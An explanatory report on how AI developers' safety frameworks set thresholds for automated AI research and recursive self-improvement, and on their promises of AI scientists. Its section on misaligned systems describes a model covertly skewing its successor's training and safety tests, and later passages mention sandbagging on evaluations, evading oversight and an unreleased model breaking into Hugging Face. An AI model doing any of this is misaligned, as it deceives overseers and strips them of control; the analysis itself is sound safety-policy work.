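# Automated AI research as a danger threshold and as a promise: how AI companies' safety frameworks bear on the AI scientists they plan to build

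## Why do AI companies list automated AI research among the dangers they watch for?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop better AI systems by choosing experiments, writing the code for them, running them and deciding what to try next. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers list it in their published safety policies, alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as an ability that could lead to catastrophe. Some of these companies have also made it a goal.

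Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described automated AI research as both a danger and a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for stronger protections once AI systems can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says this could bring enormous good in science and healthcare but might also raise the risk of people losing control of AI. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", its phrase for models that build and train models.

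On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had reached its own threshold for automated AI research. In the amendment, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic bases this finding on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones. Twenty days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

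### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding company Magic) listed automated AI research as a danger. Amazon wrote that automating AI research could speed up the development of capabilities critical for solving global challenges, but also of models that pose severe risks.

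Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model can do a certain thing, then the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger protection. The company runs evaluations, or tests of what the model can do, to find out whether it has reached that level. The "then" is the safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or filters on what users can get from the model.

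Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) sets out a plan for "early warning" tests that a model would pass some way before it reached a threshold, leaving time to prepare safeguards. The company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a model passed the tests before safeguards were ready, the company would put further development or deployment on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

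Anthropic's if-then commitment has become less binding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up that pledge in favor of more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

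The timing of safeguards also matters. A company trains a model by adjusting its weights, deploys it internally for use by its own staff and automated agents, and may release it to customers. Internal deployment often happens before public release or without it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

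For most listed dangers, public release is the obvious point to apply controls, because the feared misuse would come from people outside the company. But a model that speeds up its developer's research does so inside the company, perhaps months before a customer sees it, and a rule that applied only at release would miss it. Anthropic's current policy therefore requires the company's periodic risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

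### What "autonomy" covers

Anthropic's share filing warns of catastrophic risk from AI that operates with a high degree of autonomy, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. The word covers several things that need not go together. Suppose a company asks a model to make its next training run cheaper. How autonomous the model is depends on:

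- how long it runs before a person checks its work, which could be ten minutes or three weeks;
- what it decides for itself, from the settings of one experiment to which questions are worth studying;
- which tools and networks it can reach, from a sealed machine to the company's whole computing cluster and the open internet;
- how many copies of it run at once;
- whether it can put its results into effect, by changing the code that trains the next model, or must hand a proposal to an engineer who may turn it down.

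Companies have based thresholds on different items from this list. The second-highest level of Microsoft's "Advanced Autonomy" category, as METR quotes it, describes a model that completes tasks worth several days of human labour and recovers from complicated errors unaided. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for autonomy described a model that could acquire money or other resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

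A model's capability is there once training is over, but the company still largely decides how much autonomy to give it. The same model can work in a sealed environment under review or with free access to the computing cluster. This difference matters for everything a company might do about the danger. The company's control over autonomy is imperfect, though, and Anthropic's filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as cases in which an AI system's freedom to act led to unintended results.

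### Progress that outruns safety work

One reason for the threshold is that a company that uses its models for its own research can build the next model sooner. That model is better at research, so the one after it comes sooner still. Abilities that the framework treats separately, such as help with weapons, then appear earlier than expected, while the people who test models, build safeguards and draft laws still work at human speed.

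Anthropic's threshold formally covers several fields in which fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company currently tests only for AI research. It gives three reasons: the field suits the current strengths of AI systems, ability in it is easier to assess, and faster AI research could by itself make all the other listed threats develop very quickly.

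In 2024 Google DeepMind went further and wrote that full automation could enable "hyperbolic growth" in capabilities. In hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months). Limits on chips, electricity and the running time of experiments would prevent any real process from following that curve to the end, but two or three doublings would still be enough to overtake a safety programme planned in years.

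The main question is whether the loop feeds itself in this way. Anthropic's policy notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. But METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The bottom of that range is a modest speed-up, and Anthropic kept some of the underlying material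 confidential. The finding is decent evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, but much weaker evidence that the gains will compound.

A company may also be slow to notice an acceleration. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened, a change Zinner found by comparing the versions.

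### Misaligned systems that shape their successors

A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such an aim can do limited harm in a chatbot, but a system that helps build its successor could pass the aim on to it.

Suppose a model picks up an unintended aim in training, unnoticed, and the company has it prepare data, write training code and run safety tests for its successor. The model can skew the training so that the successor shares its aim, or skew the test results to make the successor look safe. Because the successor is more capable and has a clean record, it gets more access, and it does the same for the next model. With each round, people check less of the work directly, and more of the evidence they rely on comes from AI systems. Much of the reliance on AI that this scenario requires already exists. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent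 of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger, covering misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and expects it to apply first to systems used heavily inside major AI companies. Those systems could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. This counts as sabotage even if it isn't deliberate. To meet the threshold under the policy, a system needs extensive access but only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge, so a company could face this problem well before its research speeds up.

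The argument applies only if a model has such an aim, keeps it across many tasks and hides it. Anthropic considers this combination plausible but does not claim to have seen it. The policy suggests that, for now, a developer might address the worry fairly simply by showing that its models lack the ability to do lasting damage unnoticed, but this answer will stop working as models improve. Anthropic warns that by the time AI systems can automate AI research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, and that developers should then consider that key evidence may have been manipulated.

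### Theft or monopoly of a decisive advantage

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards its maker trained into it. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to make better models. Google DeepMind gave this as its main reason for a threshold in 2024. It wrote that with full automation, any actor with enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities beyond all the others on its list. The need for computing power rules out lone criminals but leaves states and large companies.

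The advantage from automated research can be dangerous even if nobody steals the model. A developer that automates its research first may turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot close, and whoever controls the developer would control that lead. Anthropic writes of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its recommendations for the industry include controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from using such models to cause a catastrophe. Preventing theft can make this concentration of power worse, because the better a company guards its weights, the fewer people share in what the model can do. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised a similar objection when Amodei proposed legal limits on self-improving AI. He complained that the plan did nothing to align the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that it would let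 incumbents keep out new competitors.

Not every developer accepts that automated AI research is a danger in its own right. In the framework that METR surveyed, Meta treated it as an "enabling" capability, something to allow for when testing whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. That fits the argument from speed quite well, because the harm in that argument comes through other capabilities. It fits the other two arguments badly, because a model could corrupt its successor, or a company could gain an unassailable lead, without weapons or cyberattacks.

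### Why a company cannot simply refuse the dangerous use

A company can refuse to help with biological weapons and still offer its model for other uses with fairly little disruption. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and it continually searches for ways users could get around them. The classifiers block some legitimate biologists, so Anthropic exempts trusted users. Most customers want help with things like contracts or spreadsheets and never encounter these restrictions.

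In AI research, a filter can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A request to make a training run cheaper is ordinary engineering, and the company's own staff make requests like it all day. No single answer is harmful. The danger comes from thousands of useful answers combined, as does the commercial value. The user to worry about is now the developer itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that internal tools are less restricted than the products it sells. A developer that wants the research done can still control the model's autonomy by deciding how long it runs, what it may access and who approves its changes.

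### From general autonomy to AI research

The idea of a threshold for AI research took shape over about two years. Anthropic released the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At first, the companies were largely concerned with autonomy in general. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested for autonomy with placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Google DeepMind began with one threshold for autonomy and two for machine-learning research. It justified the research thresholds by the risks of misuse and proliferation, and left misaligned AI to future work.

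The general thresholds then became less prominent. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. A month later OpenAI named AI self-improvement as one of three categories it would formally track, and put long-range autonomy and self-replication on a list for further study. By the time of METR's survey that December, Google DeepMind's framework no longer had a separate category for autonomy. It still had one for machine-learning research and had added one for misalignment.

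The change probably happened partly because AI research is easier to measure than autonomy. A company can compare a model's research with that of its own staff, but "autonomy" in general has no obvious unit of measurement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and it judged that long-range autonomy did not yet meet these criteria.

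## What do the thresholds for automated AI research say?

A company can measure how far it has automated AI research by whether its models could do the work of its research staff, how much they help its current staff, or how fast its models are improving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine these measures differently and set their thresholds at different levels. One company could therefore conclude that it had crossed its AI-research threshold while another, with equally good models improving at the same speed, concluded that it had not.

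The pace multiple measures the speed of AI progress as the current rate divided by a baseline rate. A company at a multiple of 2 makes two years of baseline progress in one year. The same multiple means a different speed if the baseline changes, and Anthropic changed its baseline twice in 2026.

### Anthropic's two levels of 2025

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It applied to systems that could "significantly advance AI development". The company saw a risk that progress would outrun safety work, and it also saw this ability as an early warning that AI might automate research in other fields. In the same update, it demoted an older threshold, for models that could replicate and adapt on their own, to a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation of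 safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the two levels that replaced this threshold in March 2025:

- AI R&D-4, for a model that could do the whole job of a junior, "remote-only" researcher at the company;
- AI R&D-5, for a model that could make effective scaling dramatically faster.

"Remote-only" limits the comparison to work a person could do from home on a computer. Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let a company get the same result with less computing.

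Anthropic treated a model as below both levels if it could not complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own. This test could not rule out either level once models completed the tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

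The rewrite removed the threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher. In May 2025 Anthropic had explained that the danger at this level generally came from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which the 2026 policy covers under its separate threshold for misaligned systems. But the policy no longer has a threshold between ordinary assistance and the automation of an entire research organisation. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder requirements.

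### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold by either of two tests. The replacement test is met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do all their work for no more than $5 billion a year. Models that did nearly everything but still needed a few people to choose the research directions would fail this test, even if they had transformed the company's research.

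The pace test can catch that case. It has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the baseline rate of progress in AI capabilities taken as a whole;
- it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity;
- if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

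Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two years' gains in one year, and those gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. A company at a pace multiple of 2 would therefore make an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

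The baseline has changed twice. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, used a fixed historical period, describing AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1, from April, replaced that period with an estimate of the rate of progress the company would expect today if AI made no significant contribution to AI research. Version 3.4 kept the estimate and added a second baseline, the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, so progress must now be double both rates.

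Let *r* be the current rate of progress, *c* the estimated rate without AI's help, and *h* the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Version 3.1 required *r* ≥ 2*c*, while version 3.4 requires *r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*).

The difference matters when progress from other sources is slowing. Suppose *h* is 1 unit a year, but chips have become so scarce that the company would now manage only 0.5 without AI. With AI's help, the actual rate is 1. This would have satisfied the doubling condition in April, because it is twice the estimated rate without AI, but it fails the condition in July because it is no faster than the company's earlier rate, *h*.

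Anthropic made the change because of cases like this one. It argued that if a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling the speed-up from AI, there is a strong case for expecting progress to continue at the same rate. This is reasonable if the worry is that capabilities will advance faster than safety work, but less reassuring if the worry is that people will lose control of the research, because in the example AI is responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold.

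The July revision also made the threshold harder to meet by requiring that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The April version required only that it "could lead to even greater acceleration". Anthropic describes the threshold as an attempt to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Four months after the July revision, the company declared that it had met the threshold.

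The pace test also shifted the threshold from what a model can do, which the 2025 levels described, to how fast a company progresses. Many models, tools and people may contribute to a doubled pace. As Zinner points out, Anthropic could therefore report in November, without contradicting itself, that the company had met the threshold but its newest released model had not. Yet Anthropic's policy still applies the label "highly capable" to a model that crosses this threshold, and some of the company's commitments depend on that label. If the company meets the threshold because of what it expects from models it has yet to build, it isn't clear which existing model, if any, should get the label.

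The definition may change again. Zinner was still quoting the same two tests on 12 November. But Anthropic is considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report).

### Why doubled productivity is not a doubled pace

Some readers of version 3.0 were unsure whether "two years of progress in one" referred to the capabilities of AI systems or to the output of the researchers who build them. In April Anthropic specified capabilities. It presented this as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, although in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The threshold is much harder to reach under this reading than it would be if it referred to researchers' output.

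In Anthropic's ninefold example, half of the progress comes from computing power, which grows threefold a year however fast the researchers work. If AI tools made every researcher twice as productive and algorithmic progress doubled as a result, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Computing power would still grow threefold, so the total gain would be 27-fold. That gain takes a year and a half at the baseline rate, so the pace multiple is 1.5.

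Even this estimate is too high, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run. A project might need five weeks of human work and five weeks of computer time. If the people work twice as fast, the project takes seven and a half weeks instead of ten, and algorithmic progress speeds up by a third. The total gain is about 13-fold a year, and the pace multiple is about 1.17. If the human work took no time, the project would still take five weeks, so algorithmic progress would only double and the pace multiple would reach only 1.5.

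| Effect of AI tools | Gain from algorithms in a year | Gain from computing power | Total gain | Pace multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Staff work twice as fast, half of each project is computer time | about 4.3× | 3× | about 13× | about 1.17 |
| Staff work twice as fast, no waiting | 9× | 3× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Staff work takes no time, half of each project is computer time | 9× | 3× | 27× | 1.5 |
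| Needed to double the pace | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

The example assumes an even split between people and computers, but real research is less rigid. Better researchers, human or artificial, can choose experiments that teach them more per hour of computer time and find ways to test ideas on small models first. AI might also speed up the growth of computing power by improving chips. Each of these would raise the multiple, so the ceiling of 1.5 applies only to the example. Still, a company that reports doubled productivity has not shown that its research is moving at close to twice the pace. The gap depends on how much of its research is waiting for computers.

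A threshold based on productivity could still give an earlier warning. Productivity is likely to rise before the pace of progress does, since new models take months to train and test.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses both kinds of measure. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High level for AI that helps staff and a Critical level for full automation. OpenAI had previously tested for self-improvement under a broader category, "Model Autonomy". It made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could cause severe harm in ways that are hard to predict, and because self-improvement needed different tests.

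A model reaches the High level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because the baseline year is fixed, small gains from successive models add up. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, every step might look small even if the company went from occasional help to near-total reliance on AI.

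OpenAI's High level concerns impact, so a model could reach it without being able to hold an engineer's job. A model that wrote excellent code and could do nothing else might qualify, if coding took up enough of a researcher's week. But giving every researcher a good assistant could speed up progress only slightly, particularly if the researchers were already short of computers. OpenAI treats the level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" and wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by then.

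The Critical level is for a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

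A leading indicator appears before the effect it signals, and a lagging indicator confirms the effect afterwards. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, which it imagines taking four weeks. This implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate, a pace multiple of 5, compared with Anthropic's 2.

OpenAI's 2024 baseline is simpler than Anthropic's because OpenAI can look up how long model improvements took that year, whereas Anthropic must estimate how fast it would now be progressing without AI. But a company with far more chips and staff than it had in 2024 will probably progress faster whether or not AI does any research. OpenAI's wording addresses this only by requiring that the model be "causing" the improvement, while Anthropic specifies which other explanations it has to weigh.

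These definitions date from 15 April 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Neither event directly concerned the AI-research levels, but OpenAI also said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, and that criticism could apply to those levels too.

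### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets out Google DeepMind's two current thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can completely replace "any team of researchers at Google" working to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost.

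Google gives no number for the acceleration level and does not say which years count as history. METR estimates Anthropic's pace at between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. A company at the bottom of that range could fairly deny a substantial acceleration, but one at the top could hardly do so. The level is also worded in the past tense, so the company must have used the model and progress must have sped up. A model with the same ability that nobody had yet used for research would not qualify.

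The automation level resembles Anthropic's replacement test but is stricter about cost. Models that did the research staff's work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times, but probably not Google's, which requires about the same cost. "Any team" is slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model must be able to replace every team. It could also mean that replacing one team is enough, which a company could achieve much sooner.

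In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment, which had been a separate, exploratory part of the framework, with machine-learning research. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks of significant harm that fall short of severe. The tracked level in the merged category covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further protections. A model could reach this level while still being a mediocre researcher. Google's list of changes includes no rewording of the acceleration and automation levels.

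### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other large developers differ on whether to have such a threshold. In the policies that METR surveyed in December 2025, Microsoft and Amazon listed automated AI research as a danger, while xAI did not and Meta gave it no separate threshold. The "Advanced Autonomy" level that METR quotes from Microsoft's policy is defined by general ability, and a model could reach it without speeding up AI research. These four companies may have revised their policies since then, as Anthropic and Google have.

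### The three companies' thresholds compared

The table sorts the levels by what they test.

| Company and date | Replacement of staff | Pace of progress | Help to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI R&D-4: one entry-level, remote-only researcher | AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration of effective scaling | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Pace multiple of 2, observed or expected, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | None |
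| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical (leading indicator): a superhuman research agent | Critical (lagging indicator): pace multiple of 5 against 2024, for several months | High: equal to a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher |
| Google, April 2026 | Automation level: any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Acceleration level: substantial acceleration from historical rates | None |

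OpenAI's superhuman agent fits the replacement column only roughly. OpenAI sets no limit on cost, so an agent could outperform every human scientist at research and still be too expensive to replace them. An agent that isn't superhuman could also be cheap enough that the company replaces its staff with it.

### Should a threshold wait for proof?

A company could make more than a year's worth of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator, because the faster pace has to last "several" months. OpenAI doesn't say how many months that is. If it means six, a company that reaches a pace multiple of 5 on 1 January and stays there meets the indicator on 1 July, after 5 × 6 = 30 months of such progress. At four weeks a generation, it has gone through six generations of models by then. With Anthropic's ninefold baseline year, the gain in effective scale over those six months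 would be 243-fold, compared with threefold at the normal rate. If "several" means three months, the company still makes 15 months of progress and goes through three generations before it meets the indicator.

Anthropic's test could apply much earlier to the same company, because it requires only a doubling and the company may act on what it expects. If the company already forecast in December a doubling caused largely by AI and likely to accelerate further, it could declare the threshold met before the fast half-year began.

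A company could also stay below a multiple of 5 and still make a lot of progress. At a multiple of 3, it would make six years of baseline progress in two years without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. By then, most of the dangers that justify a threshold, such as weapons-related abilities that arrive before anyone has prepared for them, would have had plenty of time to appear.

So a threshold that depends on the lagging indicator may be reached after a warning would have been most useful. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but by then it might already be running models several generations beyond the one that started the acceleration. Zinner similarly says of Anthropic's evidence that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

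A lagging indicator is still useful. One quick generation might be due to luck or a year of accumulated work, and requiring the faster pace to last several months screens out such cases. The indicator also measures the acceleration people fear, whereas a test of a single agent measures a possible cause of it. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from a model alone. If that is correct, a company's progress could speed up dramatically without any superhuman agent, and only a measure of pace would show it.

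A measure of pace is also harder for a model to fool. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on an evaluation than it would in real use, as a subject for further research. If a model hid its research ability during a test, but new models began appearing every four weeks once it was put to work, the faster pace would reveal that ability.

When a threshold depends on a company's forecast, the company can act in time, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast. The company is free to declare the threshold met early, but also to forecast a slowdown and declare nothing. Zinner notes that Anthropic's November filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

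A threshold that either kind of evidence can trigger avoids the worst of each problem. Google partly does this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to flag that a model may reach one of them before the next full assessment. OpenAI's Critical level already works this way, because a superhuman agent meets it as soon as it exists, but such an agent is hard to recognise. An agent might write better code than any person and run experiments faster, yet choose worse questions than a good doctoral student, and OpenAI's definition gives no way to decide whether that agent is superhuman. If the company can't agree on the answer, the threshold will in practice depend on the lagging indicator.

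## What have the same companies promised from AI scientists, and is it the listed danger?

An AI scientist is a system meant to carry out research in any field, from forming hypotheses to testing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all forecast such systems or built parts of them, usually for medicine, mathematics or energy. OpenAI has also promised an automated AI researcher, which would do research on AI itself. Such a system would come very close to the capability that OpenAI ranks as Critical in its own safety framework.

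It is less clear whether the systems promised for other sciences are instances of the listed danger. A system that finds new drugs is one only if it could also speed up AI research.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. On 6 September 2026, a day after acknowledging another incident of misaligned behaviour, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

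OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction to complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own measurements, people stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wrote that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

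OpenAI has described the researcher planned for 2028 less precisely. The September post describes a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), "enabling iterative improvements". *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has spoken of "a whole research lab in a data center" whose systems work indefinitely and coherently, as people do.

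Altman and Pachocki (2026) make the most modest promise. In *Built for broad benefit*, they wrote in June that AI systems might do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside OpenAI's own researchers by March 2028. OpenAI could meet that goal with people still doing half the work, whereas a whole research lab in a data centre would hardly need them.

The researcher belongs to the first of three aims that Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, set out on the day of the intern announcement:

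- to navigate the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment and finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop;
- to deliver the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible;
- to give everyone a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability).

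OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeated these aims two weeks later. Altman and Pachocki's June list had treated the automated researcher as a goal in itself, but in September it became a means of getting through a dangerous period.

OpenAI's promises to scientists in other fields assume much less autonomy. In the company's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, who led its science programme, described researchers using its models to work on open problems, interpret complex data and get through experiments faster. OpenAI also gives these fields lower priority. Pachocki wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that, but that it considered recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

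OpenAI treats safety as an unsolved problem that an automated AI researcher could help solve. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and Altman and Pachocki think people will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment.

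If OpenAI needs the automated researcher to solve alignment, it will have to use the researcher before alignment is solved. Pachocki's answer is to go step by step, using automated research to build a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for each more capable system. That could work as long as people can check the results. They can rerun an experiment that the AI reports, but it will be much harder to check the AI's judgement that a successor smarter than both it and them has no hidden aims.

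OpenAI became more guarded during the autumn. On 21 September it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said its reporting should not be taken as "an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

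Yet Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI focuses its research "towards RSI" because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that this did not make a great acceleration the right choice for the whole field. His statement and the later ones are compatible only if the word "full" is an important qualification. On that reading, OpenAI wants AI systems to do much of the work of improving AI, with people still taking part.

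### Amodei's country of geniuses

Anthropic's best-known promise comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It would work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It would have internet access and could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

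His main forecast is that such a system would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the current pace. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of broadly useful discoveries, such as cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Talented researchers often make these discoveries with modest resources, so adding many more such researchers could make the discoveries much more frequent. He doesn't forecast a larger speed-up because cells and animals grow at their own speed, clinical trials take years, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

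The essay takes safety for granted. Amodei set out to describe a world in which everything goes right, and said he normally concentrates on the risks because they stand in the way of that future. He also spent little time on AI systems that improve AI. He rejected the idea that intelligence might build on itself and solve every problem almost at once, arguing that the physical world is too slow.

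In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the same capability as he had in 2024, but now treated safety as an open problem. He imagined 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and asked what a national security adviser should fear from them, beginning with whether they would turn against everyone else. He also wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models and might be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. By the end of November 2026 he had come out against full recursive self-improvement. He did not withdraw the medical forecast, but he now expected a dangerous period before it came true.

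### Google DeepMind's assistants

Google DeepMind's promises concern particular systems, which have much less autonomy. In February 2025, Google announced the AI co-scientist, a group of agents that run on its Gemini models. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, a third ranks them through head-to-head comparisons, and a fourth combines and improves the best ones. The scientist gets a ranked list with suggested experiments and decides which, if any, to run.

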